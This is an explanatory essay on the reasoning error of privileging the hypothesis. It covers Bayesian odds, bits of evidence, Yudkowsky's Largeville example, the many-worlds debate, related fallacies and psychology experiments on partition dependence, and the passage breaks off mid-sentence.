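# Privileging the hypothesis: why a candidate model needs evidence before it gets significant prior weight

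## How evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis

Privileging the hypothesis is the error of singling out one possibility for attention, or giving it a sizeable probability, without evidence that favours it over its many rivals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, named the error in his 2009 essay *Privileging the Hypothesis*. In 2017 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum on the same subjects, used the idea to criticise a class of forecasts about when AI will match human intelligence.

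Suppose a parcel goes missing in a block of flats. The courier's card reads "left with a neighbour" but gives no flat number, and there are 200 neighbours. Someone suggests that the man in 4C might have it, though nobody has a reason to think he is more likely to have it than any of the other 199. From then on, people talk about him. They recall that he was slow to answer the door last week and seemed to have a cardboard box in his hall. They start to treat each detail that fits him as a clue, without asking how many other households it would fit just as well.

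Besides causing some awkwardness for the man in 4C, a groundless suspicion can leave the person who holds it far too confident, even if they weigh every later clue correctly, because their starting probability was too high. A little probability theory shows how large that error can get.

### Priors and likelihood ratios

A hypothesis is a claim that may be true or false, such as "the man in 4C has the parcel". The hypothesis space is the set of all possible answers. Here it has 200 members, and exactly one is true if the card is accurate. Their probabilities must add up to 100%, so raising the probability for 4C lowers the total for the other households. The prior of a hypothesis is its probability before a given piece of evidence is considered. With nothing to tell the neighbours apart, each hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

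Evidence updates the prior through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. *Bayes' rule*, a University of Dundee text on forensic statistics, also calls this the "Bayes factor". People tend to forget to consider how probable the evidence is under the other hypothesis. A box in the hall fits the idea that 4C has the parcel, but if most households have a box in the hall, the ratio is close to 1 and the box barely changes the probability that 4C has it.

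Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, takes its simplest form in odds. A probability of 1 in 200 is the same as odds of 1 to 199. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. Suppose the courier came at eleven on a weekday morning, when about a quarter of the residents are at home, and the man in 4C was at home. He was certainly there if he took the parcel, and there was a 1 in 4 chance he was there if he didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1. The odds go from 1:199 to 4:199, a probability of just under 2%, so he still very probably doesn't have the parcel, even though the clue is real evidence against him. Counting the residents gives the same answer, since about 50 of the other 199 were also at home that morning.

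The rule can also compare two candidates without considering the others. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an entry in an online guide to mathematics, uses the example of two suspects in a murder game, Professor Plum and Miss Scarlet, with prior odds of 1 to 2. The weapon was a lead pipe. If Plum were the murderer, there would be a 60% chance that he used a pipe; for Scarlet, the chance would be 6%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10 to 1, and the posterior odds are (1:2) × (10:1), or 5 to 1 for Plum. These relative odds are correct however much probability belongs to everyone else in the house, so they don't show whether either suspect did it. If the two were picked at random from a thousand guests, Plum is still very unlikely to be the murderer, and comparing him only with Scarlet would not reveal this.

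### Bits of evidence

One bit of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis, which is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. A ratio of 4 to 1 is two bits, 8 to 1 is three, and in general the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so the bits from independent pieces of evidence add up. If two neighbours both repeat what a third told them, their reports aren't independent and count as one piece of evidence.

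In a space of a million equally likely candidates, each starts at odds of 1 to 999,999. Twenty bits of evidence for one candidate double its odds twenty times, a factor of 1,048,576. Its odds are then 1,048,576 to 999,999, or about even.

| Bits in favour of one candidate | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999,999 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1 : 977 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.05 : 1 | 51% |
| 23 | 8.4 : 1 | 89% |
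| 27 | 134 : 1 | 99.3% |

A question with a million possible answers takes more than million-to-one evidence to settle. Yudkowsky's essay *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* illustrates this with a lottery that has 131,115,985 possible combinations. If a test passes the winning ticket and only one in 131 million losing tickets, then testing every combination leaves, on average, one losing ticket alongside the winner, with no way to choose between them.

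The essay then gives the example of a black box that always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for a quarter of the losing ones, so each beep is worth two bits of evidence. If fourteen independent boxes all beep for a combination, they provide 28 bits, which makes the odds about 2 to 1 that it is the winner. Reducing the chance of error below 1% takes about 34 bits. Someone with ten boxes who stops at the first combination that sets them all off will probably have a losing one. A given losing combination has less than a one-in-a-million chance of setting off all ten, but there are so many combinations that well over a hundred losing ones would do so.

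This happens in real screening programmes. Arbital works through an HIV test for Chinese blood donors, of whom about 1 in 100,000 carried the virus. The entry doesn't name the study behind that figure, but the arithmetic holds for any equally rare disease. The test detects 99.7% of infections and gives a false alarm for 0.2% of healthy people, so a positive result is about 500 times as likely for an infected donor as for a healthy one, which is about nine bits of evidence. That moves the odds of infection from 1:100,000 to about 1:200, so a donor who tests positive is still about 99.5% likely to be healthy.

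Twenty bits of evidence often take only a second to get. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling a stranger his name. The prior odds that a given person is named Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million. Once he has said it, most listeners would happily bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows the same name. One short sentence has shifted the odds by a factor of 20 million, or roughly 24 bits. So asking for evidence before taking a hypothesis seriously need not mean asking for much work, and the courier saying "I left it at 4C" would be enough.

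### What a prior is prior to

Requiring evidence before assigning a hypothesis a large prior seems backwards, because a prior is what a person believes before seeing the evidence.

In *Probability theory*, a standard work on this way of reasoning, the physicist Jaynes (2003) cautioned that "prior" does not necessarily mean earlier in time. He defined prior information as whatever a reasoner knows beyond the data under analysis, including all their past experience (section *Prior probabilities*). Where to draw the line between the two is a matter of convenience, so a probability that one person treats as a prior may be another person's posterior. For example, the 2% figure for the man in 4C was a posterior when the news came that he had been at home, and it becomes the prior when the next clue arrives.

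A prior comes before one particular observation, but it can draw on earlier knowledge, and a large prior has to be justified by that knowledge. Arbital cautions that the figures in the HIV example hold for people screened at random. Someone who takes the test because of a specific worry needs different figures, because they already have evidence that raises their prior, and they could say what it is. Anyone else who assigns a large prior can fairly be asked what their evidence is. Giving one candidate among a million a prior of 50% implies already having about twenty bits of evidence. If the person can't point to anything that would supply those bits, the 50% is a mistake, however carefully they handle later evidence.

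Finding the right prior is still hard. Jaynes wrote that there is no single universal rule for turning what one knows into a number, though he counted four general principles that had worked on many kinds of problem. Suppes (2007), in *Where do Bayesian priors come from?*, complained that the literature on the foundations of statistics had almost nothing detailed on how differences in past experience shape a prior. Equal shares are a sensible start for 200 flats, where nothing distinguishes one door from the next, but a poor one for "either he has it or he hasn't", because they would give 4C a probability of 50% without any evidence.

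A lack of evidence doesn't reduce a hypothesis's probability to zero either. The man in 4C keeps his 1 in 200 probability, the same as everybody else. Assigning a probability of zero would also be a mistake, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero, so no later discovery could raise them.

### Conservation of expected evidence

People sometimes defend an unsupported hypothesis by pointing to the evidence that may yet turn up for it. A short theorem shows why that prospect is worth nothing today. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis, P(E) for the probability of seeing some piece of evidence, and P(H|E) for the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. Either the evidence appears or it doesn't, so the cases in which H is true divide into those two groups, and

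P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

The present probability of a hypothesis equals the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and its textbook name is the law of total expectation.

Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that a patient's fever comes from a bacterial infection and prescribes an antibiotic. Of patients with such an infection, 95% improve within two days, and 45% of patients without one improve anyway. The chance of improvement is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9. If the patient improves, the probability of infection rises to (0.9 × 0.95) / 0.9, or 95%. If not, it drops to (0.9 × 0.05) / 0.1, or 45%. Before seeing the result, the doctor has a 90% chance of gaining 5 percentage points of confidence and a 10% chance of losing 45, so the expected change is zero.

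It can be hard to notice when one's own reasoning breaks the rule, because one usually sees only the outcome that happened. Yudkowsky takes an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers treated an evil life as proof that a woman was a witch, but they treated a good life as proof too, since they believed witches take care to appear virtuous. If both findings raised the probability of guilt, the average probability after learning how she lived would be higher than the probability before, which the equation rules out. So a good life can be evidence of witchcraft only if an evil life is evidence against it.

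The theorem fixes the average of the possible changes in probability at zero, but it doesn't fix the size of any single change. The doctor's confidence should halve if the fever persists, for example. But anyone who expects their opinion to move in a particular direction on average should already have moved it.

### Timelines and time horizons

Forecasts about AI apply this arithmetic to dates. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can, though sources differ on the exact threshold. A timeline is a probability distribution over when AGI or another stated milestone will arrive. The hypotheses are the possible dates, plus "never". Writers often quote only the median, the date by which the probability reaches 50%. For example, the 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* says the pace of progress suggests a median of three years to AGI.

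A forecasting model uses assumptions and calculations to turn data, such as past rates of progress, into a timeline. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one that estimates the time until AI research and development is almost fully automated, a milestone short of AGI on most definitions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also produces the measurement that many such forecasts now use. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve of its success rate against the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve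 crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the AI can complete, and the AI typically finishes several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The figure is also imprecise, especially at high values. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Tenfold increases can also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the jump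 from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those completion times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

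## The argument that picking out a hypothesis takes evidence

Yudkowsky's example in *Privileging the Hypothesis* is a murder in Largeville, a town of a million people. The killer stabbed someone in an alley, and the police have no fingerprints or witnesses. One detective admits that they have no idea who did it, then suggests they consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, who lives at 128 Ordinary Lane, because it could have been him.

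The detective is only asking colleagues to spend some time on the possibility that Mortimer is guilty, not accusing him. Yudkowsky holds that even this violates Mortimer's rights unless the detective has a reason for choosing him. Hearsay from an informant would be enough, even if a court wouldn't accept it, but the detective should already have the reason when he first mentions Mortimer's name.

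Yudkowsky then has three detectives each put forward a personal enemy: brown-haired Mortimer, black-haired Frederick, and blonde Helen. A witness turns up after all and reports that the person leaving the scene had brown hair, so the police conclude that Mortimer did it.

Suppose the witness is right and a quarter of the town has brown hair. Then 250,000 people fit the description, and the probability that Mortimer is the killer has risen from 1 in a million to 1 in 250,000. The likelihood ratio is 4 to 1, or two bits, the same as for the man in 4C who happened to be at home. Frederick and Helen are ruled out, which leaves only Mortimer on the list, but the list was never likely to contain the killer. The chance that it did was 3 in a million before the witness spoke and is 4 in a million now. The police have reasoned as if the killer had to be one of the three people they named. To bring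 Mortimer to even odds, they would need nine more independent clues as strong as the hair colour.

### How much evidence it takes to find a candidate

Yudkowsky uses "locating the hypothesis" for the step that the police skipped, which is gathering enough evidence to pick one hypothesis, or a short list, out of a large space. He illustrates it with a billion boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and detectors that each give one bit of evidence. If each detector always beeps for the diamond and beeps for half of the empty boxes, one detector leaves about 500 million empty boxes and a second leaves 250 million. After 27 detectors, seven or eight empty boxes remain, plus the box with the diamond, which is few enough to examine one by one. Four more detectors cut the expected number of empty boxes to about 0.5, and a box that has set off all 31 has a 68% chance of holding the diamond.

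So it took 27 bits to get from a billion boxes to about ten, and only four to choose among those. The proportions depend on the size of the space. Cutting N equally likely candidates to a short list of k takes log₂(N/k) bits, and bringing one of the k to about even odds takes another log₂ k. Finding the short list therefore takes more evidence whenever N is greater than k², which for a short list of ten means more than a hundred candidates. For the 200 flats, the two steps take similar amounts, 4.3 and 3.3 bits, while for the million people of Largeville they take 16.6 and 3.3. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Privileging the Hypothesis* claims only that locating the true hypothesis "often" takes more evidence than choosing among the remaining alternatives.

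Suppose that after a meeting about Mortimer a detective thinks there is a 10% chance he did it. Those are odds of 1 to 9, when they should be 1 to 999,999. They are too high by a factor of about 111,000, as if the detective had 17 bits of evidence that nobody has collected. Two clues then come in, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favor of Mortimer's guilt, and the detective updates correctly on both. The odds go to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. The right answer is 16 to 999,999, or about 1 in 62,500. Both sets of odds have grown sixteenfold, so the detective's are still too high by the same factor. Correct updating never removes this error, though it stops mattering if the evidence becomes overwhelming.

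A little evidence isn't always enough to avoid the error, which the wiki defines as singling out a hypothesis on "insufficient" evidence. Three bits of evidence against Mortimer would make him eight times as likely to be the killer, but at 1 in 125,000 he would still be too unlikely a suspect to single out for discussion.

### Which parts are arithmetic and which are psychology

The argument rests on four claims. There are many possible answers. Without evidence, each answer has only a tiny share of the probability. People tend to give a hypothesis under discussion more attention than that share justifies. The extra attention distorts what they believe and where they search.

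Only the claim about shares is arithmetic. Probabilities add up to 100%, so no more than ten rival answers can have 10% each, and the average share among a million answers is one in a million. The shares are surely unequal in Largeville, where a toddler is a less likely killer than a man with convictions for assault, but the average is the same, so a name picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of being the right one. We can't establish by arithmetic that people do pick names at random. If killers come to a detective's mind even slightly more often than innocent people do, then a detective thinking of Mortimer is weak evidence against him.

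The size of the space depends on the question and on how one divides the answers. Largeville has a known population, but nobody has a list of all possible theories of physics. Anyone can also make a space look small by grouping its members, as "either he has it or he hasn't" did with the 200 flats.

Suppose the town has 50 detectives who each work 2,000 hours a year. A millionth of their combined time is six minutes a year, so almost any meeting about Mortimer gives him more than his share of attention. This is hard to avoid once his name has come up, and it need not do much harm if everyone still believes he is one suspect in a million.

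Whether they do go on believing it is a question for psychology. Yudkowsky writes that it is human nature to look for confirmation, and that people treat anything they think about as being "in the running", so when a rival hypothesis becomes less likely, they assume this one has become more likely. He cites no experiments for either claim. The effect on the search for evidence is easier to see. Detectives who investigate only Mortimer will learn where he was that night and whom he had quarrelled with, but they won't learn this about anybody else, so they can't tell how many other people the facts would fit.

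In the comments under *Privileging the Hypothesis*, one reader argued that privileging the hypothesis is a human bias and not a fallacy, because a perfectly rational investigator could consider the town's inhabitants in any order and still give each the right probability. Another reader replied that machines can have the same problem. A speech recogniser that works from a fixed set of phrases will match an unexpected sound to the nearest phrase in the set, however poor the match. Both readers seem right. The ideal investigator avoids the problem by considering every possibility, which the speech recogniser can't do and people rarely can.

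Yudkowsky writes that, when a question has a great many possible answers, "attention without evidence is more than halfway to belief without evidence". In the box example, it takes 27 of the 31 bits, well over half, to justify putting a box on a short list of ten. But a person can think about a box without giving it a one-in-ten chance, so the claim is true of people only if thinking about a hypothesis tends to raise their estimate of it.

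### Moving doubt onto an outsider

Uncertainty about one question can also make a largely unrelated answer seem more plausible than the evidence warrants. Yudkowsky's example is a creationist who points to a dispute about some part of evolutionary theory, says that nobody knows which theory is right, and concludes that intelligent design may be right. Intelligent design is the claim that a designer, rather than an unguided natural process, produced certain features of living things. But the biologists in the dispute are unsure which natural account is correct, which gives them no reason to doubt that the correct account is natural.

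Suppose that three versions of evolutionary theory have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 19.9%, which leaves 0.1% for everything outside natural explanation. If biologists became less sure which version was right and gave each 33.3%, the remainder would still be 0.1%. If instead a discovery refuted the leading version and was equally probable under all the other views, the other two versions would rise to 60% and 39.8%, and the remainder would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

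So doubt does move a little probability to the outside hypotheses, as Yudkowsky allows. But that probability is divided among them in proportion to their prior probabilities. They include design by the God of the Bible, by Allah, or by any of countless gods that nobody worships. To gain more than its proportionate share, a hypothesis needs a likelihood ratio in its favour.

Some readers didn't accept that the God of the Bible is an arbitrary pick. One wrote that the Bible and the Koran are enough to draw attention to the gods they describe, because each has millions of adherents who say its teachings have made them better people. Another added that listening to what large groups of people believe is nothing like inventing an idea at random. These replies fairly answer the charge that there is no reason to consider these gods. They don't help the creationist's argument, because the scriptures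 and their followers existed before the dispute in biology, and the dispute doesn't make them stronger evidence.

### The quantum mechanics example

Yudkowsky's other scientific example, from quantum mechanics, is far more contentious. Physicists describe a quantum system by a wavefunction, which can combine several states in a superposition. A radioactive atom, for example, can be in a superposition of decayed and undecayed states. If the equation that governs the wavefunction applies to everything, the superposition spreads to a detector beside the atom and then to the person who reads the detector. Yet that person sees only one result. One response is to add a process called collapse, which removes all the alternatives but one. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, there is no collapse, and each alternative continues as a branch of the world with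 its own copy of the observer. Physicists calculate the chance of each result with a formula called the Born rule, and they disagree about whether many-worlds can explain why the rule works.

In 2009 Yudkowsky discussed this on video with Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher then at MIT. By Yudkowsky's account, Aaronson admitted that there was no concrete evidence for collapse or for a single world, but said that some might turn up and that many-worlds still left the Born rule unexplained. Yudkowsky called this privileging the hypothesis. He wrote that there must be a trillion better ways to explain the Born rule than by adding collapse, which would be the only discontinuous, faster-than-light law in physics and would have many other unique faults. He thought that people took collapse seriously only because of a historical accident, and that uncertainty about how to explain the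 Born rule should be spread mostly over theories with the usual character of physical law.

The admission isn't in the transcript of the conversation with Aaronson, which volunteers made for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, *New Transcript*, 2013). In *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*, Yudkowsky and Aaronson agree that the Born rule is a large gap in present understanding. But when Yudkowsky asked him to accept that filling that gap was no more likely to yield a single world than a flat earth, Aaronson declined, and said that a single world would always remain a fairly attractive possibility. He thought all the interpretations were poor and many-worlds less poor than the rest. He compared the situation to a debate on the origin of life in about 1700, when even the least bad theory was missing the main idea because nobody had yet thought of natural selection.

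That comparison is an argument for leaving some probability for theories nobody has thought of, which is close to the opposite of privileging a particular theory. Yudkowsky accepted the argument but insisted that any such theory would include many worlds. He asked why the successor to quantum mechanics should include the miracle of a single world rather than a teapot beyond Pluto. Aaronson replied that a teapot would add far more Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest full description) than saying there is one world. Yudkowsky thought that a law of physics that kept one whole world and deleted all the others would be highly specific. They disagreed about the prior probability of a single world, and neither had a way to calculate it.

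Three years later Aaronson, in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, made a stronger case. He granted that many-worlds is the obvious reading of quantum mechanics if the theory describes the whole universe and nobody discovers anything that changes the picture. But physicists have never tested the theory where gravity matters, and they don't know how to combine the two in general. He described a proposed experiment to test whether a gravitational field can be in a superposition of two slightly different states. He expected it to confirm quantum mechanics. If it didn't, that single result would rule out the other worlds, whereas he could think of no plausible discovery that would put the earth back at the centre of the solar system. He wouldn't give odds much more informative than 50/50 on whether the theory's linearity, the property that lets superpositions persist, extends to everyday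 scales.

Aaronson's point about untested scales gives him a reason for doubt now, not just a hope that evidence may turn up. It is less clear how much it favours a single world in particular, because quantum mechanics could fail in many ways at large scales and the 50% has to cover all of them. Aaronson thinks that a wide range of discoveries would make it reasonable to treat our own branch as special, and Yudkowsky would say the range is tiny. The question is at least open to experiment in principle. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson noted that under many-worlds one could get two clearly different states of a person's brain to interfere with each other, while theories with a physical collapse imply that one couldn't. He also said that Yudkowsky considered many-worlds as settled as evolution, but that he didn't. Still, Aaronson was never a champion of collapse. In *The Zen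 Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, he later described all the interpretations as crutches and Everett's as the best one for most students.

Other critics questioned whether the Largeville reasoning applies to physics. In Largeville every hypothesis has the form "citizen X did it", so one can count the hypotheses and see that picking any one name is arbitrary. Porter (2009), in *Why Many-Worlds Is Not The Rationally Favored Interpretation*, objected that the interpretations of quantum mechanics are too different from one another, and too unfinished, to be treated this way. Nobody has put them into a common framework where one could compare their complexity. He also denied that a single-world theory has to start with many worlds and then delete some. The wavefunction might describe one object in one state, and its strange numbers might derive from the probabilities of some deeper theory.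 He judged many-worlds "not proven".

One reader of *Privileging the Hypothesis* pointed out that the evidence for quantum mechanics consists of experimental results that occur as often as the Born rule predicts. If many-worlds doesn't yield the Born rule, it doesn't predict those results, so they aren't evidence for it. Broderick (2009), in *against Many Worlds QT*, had circulated an abstract in which the physicist Adrian Kent argued similarly that no known version of Everett's theory accounts for the appearance of probabilities without ad hoc postulates. Yudkowsky answered, in the conversation with Aaronson, that single-world theories don't explain the frequencies either. They take them as given and then add a mechanism that removes the other worlds. A many-worlds theory that also took the Born rule as given would be no worse off, though it would lose some of the simplicity its supporters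 admire. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was more sympathetic to Everett, found in *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) that only a small fraction of the usual objections are specific to quantum mechanics, and that the most controversial issues also arise in settings unrelated to it. If so, giving up many-worlds wouldn't resolve those issues.

The same reader accused Yudkowsky of privileging a hypothesis himself, because he seemed to have gone straight from evidence against collapse to belief in many-worlds. There are other options, such as treating the wavefunction as only a device for calculating probabilities. Evidence against collapse raises the probability of many-worlds, but if that evidence is equally probable under the other remaining interpretations, it raises their probabilities by the same factor. Another reader objected that they had perceived exactly one world all their life. The reply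 was that people would also perceive exactly one world if many-worlds were true, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Yudkowsky is right that an unexplained Born rule is not evidence for a single world unless some single-world theory explains it better. His claim that picking out a single world is as arbitrary as picking out Mortimer is much weaker, because it requires a count or ranking of the possible theories that nobody has.

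### How the error differs from its neighbours

Privileging the hypothesis is different from the prosecutor's fallacy, though one reader equated the two, and others also thought that Yudkowsky had only renamed a known mistake. The prosecutor's fallacy is confusing the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a matching person is innocent. It is a kind of base-rate neglect, which means judging by the specific evidence and forgetting how rare the thing was to begin with. Suppose the killer left blood in the alley, and it matches Mortimer and one in 100,000 of everyone else. Anybody who concludes that Mortimer is 99.999% likely to be guilty has neglected the base rate, since about ten innocent people in Largeville also match, and the true figure is about 1 in 11. But the match still provides nearly 17 bits of evidence, which is an excellent reason to bring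 up his name. The detective who first proposed Mortimer had no evidence to misread. Someone can also take every base rate into account and multiply every likelihood ratio correctly, yet still begin from a prior that is far too high.

Russell's teapot concerns the burden of proof. The philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to see, and argued that nobody is obliged to believe in it just because nobody can disprove it. A person could agree with Russell and still spend a year investigating the teapot. Yudkowsky demands evidence before the investigation starts, even from someone thinking alone, with no opponent to shift the burden onto. People also often put the burden of proof on whoever challenges an established view, whereas Yudkowsky's requirement gives established views no advantage. When Aaronson remarked that the Copenhagen interpretation,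 the traditional account with collapse, had come before many-worlds, Yudkowsky replied that coming first "has no rational meaning".

The argument has a close mathematical connection to Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, although the razor can't help choose between Mortimer and Frederick because "Mortimer did it" is as simple as "Frederick did it". It takes about 20 binary digits to specify one inhabitant out of a million, and about 20 bits of evidence to bring that inhabitant to even odds. In formal versions of the razor, each extra digit in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves its prior, so each digit requires one more bit of evidence. Yudkowsky extends the principle from belief to attention, saying that a more complicated proposition should also take more work to bring up for discussion.

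The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating two claims together as more probable than one of them alone. "Mortimer did it out of jealousy" can't be more probable than "Mortimer did it". If the chance that Mortimer did it is 1 in a million, and jealousy is behind one murder in five, the chance that he did it out of jealousy is 1 in 5 million. This error is distinct from privileging the hypothesis, because a detective can commit the fallacy about a suspect who deserves suspicion, and can privilege a suspect without adding a story. The two often occur together because adding a motive and a quarrel makes an unsupported suspicion more vivid but less probable. Yudkowsky would require a separate justification for each part of the story, first for mentioning it and again for believing it.

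Testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it is another mistake, because it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the police search the town's shop records and find that Helen bought a knife in the week of the murder. The killer certainly bought one that week, and so did one in a thousand of the other residents. The purchase has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1, so it raises the probability that Helen is the killer from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000. If the police then cite the knife again to confirm their suspicion, they multiply the odds by another thousand and arrive at even odds. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay argued that searching through data for hypotheses is not inherently wrong, if one keeps track of the priors and prefers the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability over the one with the highest likelihood ratio. By that standard, the police may look into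 Helen, at 1 in 1,000, before they look into Mortimer.

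## Experiments on whether considering a hypothesis makes it seem likelier

Three decades before Yudkowsky wrote about Largeville, psychologists were testing whether paying attention to a possibility makes people think it more likely. They found that it often does, though usually by a modest amount, and that the effect is largest when the possibility is listed as a separate answer.

### Imagining or explaining an outcome

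Shortly before the US presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Gerald Ford had won and others to imagine that Jimmy Carter had. He reported in 1978 that people tended to rate a candidate's chances higher if they had imagined that candidate winning. Imagining a Carter victory gives no evidence about how anyone will vote, so the two groups should have given the same answers on average.

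Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in 1991 and concluded that people generally become more confident in a hypothesis after explaining it or imagining it to be true. He suggested that to do either, they have to assume temporarily that the hypothesis is true, and that this leads them to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour and look less hard for alternatives. For example, a neighbour trying to explain why the man in 4C would keep a parcel takes the box in his hall to be that parcel.

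Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Doing so made the disease seem likelier when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. So a far-fetched hypothesis may seem less likely when people try to fill in the details.

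### Causes left off the list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each branch would be the cause. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People attributed 7.8% of failures to the seventh branch.

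Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, so "all other problems" now included those causes. The first group had given everything in this wider category a total of 46.8%, but the second group gave it 14%. Most of that 46.8% went to the causes still listed, and the battery alone rose from 26% to 43%.

*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reports that experts also underrated the causes missing from a fault tree. *Fault Trees* reports that people rated a branch as more important when it was shown as two separate branches, though adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

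Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such results. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If s(H) is the strength of the evidence that a description H brings to mind, and A is the alternative, then

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

A more detailed description usually brings more to mind. If "natural causes" has a strength of 6 and "unnatural causes" a strength of 4, the probability of natural causes is 60%. If mentioning cancer and heart disease raises the 6 to 8, that probability rises to 67%, even though the question is about the same deaths.

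In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged the components separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which add up to 73%. When there are only two possibilities, the theory implies that people's probabilities for them should add up to 100%, and Tversky and Koehler found that they did.

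People might reasonably take the researcher's choice of question as a hint. If a psychologist asks about cancer, perhaps cancer is common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A telephone number gives no clue about family size, yet the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The participants overrated hypotheses they knew were arbitrary, and the detective who picks Mortimer for no reason is in much the same position.

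### Equal shares for whatever is on the list

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003) proposed a simpler mechanism, in which people who know little about a question start by giving every option the same probability, then adjust for what they know, usually by too little. Their answers therefore depend on how the question divides up the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence.

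Fox and Rottenstreich asked University of Chicago students the same question about the following week's weather, worded in two ways. Some gave the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day, which suggests two options, yes and no, and their median answer was 30%. Others gave the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven options, and their median answer was 15%, close to one in seven.

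That experiment had only 94 participants. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans, after fixing their method and standard for success in advance. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the yes-or-no wording first, then the result for the wording that suggests a longer list.

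| Event | Equal shares | Median answers in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50%, 14% | 24%, 15% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 50%, 14% | 20%, 15% |
| IBM rises more than the other 29 stocks in the Dow Jones index | 50%, 3% | 10%, 5% |
| The hottest day of the week is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 60%, 71% |
| K.T. gets one of 10 jobs for 100 applicants | 50%, 10% | 70%, 50% |

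On the weekday question, the longer-list wording raised people's answers, as the equal-shares theory implies. If the wording simply made people cautious, it would have lowered their answers there too. The effect also appeared on the K.T. question, even though participants had some relevant information from reading part of a letter that described her as bright and hardworking but rather set in her ways.

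Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003, and the difference for IBM was too small to distinguish from chance. That fits the theory poorly, because equal shares would make the IBM gap the widest of the five. The effect also disappeared when people chose between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM came top. In the original version, with General Motors in place of IBM, 23% took the gamble under the yes-or-no wording and 11% under the other. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. The original researchers had paid out on some of the choices, whereas Ding and Feldman's participants got a flat fee whatever they chose. A reviewer quoted in Espinosa (2025), *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, suggested that choosing may work differently from stating a probability.

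Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a catalogue of repeated studies, lists it as "mixed". Both labels are fair because the effect on stated probabilities is real but varies a good deal from question to question.

### From three options to four

Suppose a train is late, and a passenger has to divide 100% between a signal fault, a staff shortage and anything else. A passenger with no idea of the cause might give each a third. If the list also names an animal on the line, each of the four gets 25%, and the animal gets that much only because it was mentioned.

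Most passengers know something about trains, so a more realistic model mixes equal shares with knowledge. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, used a model of this kind:

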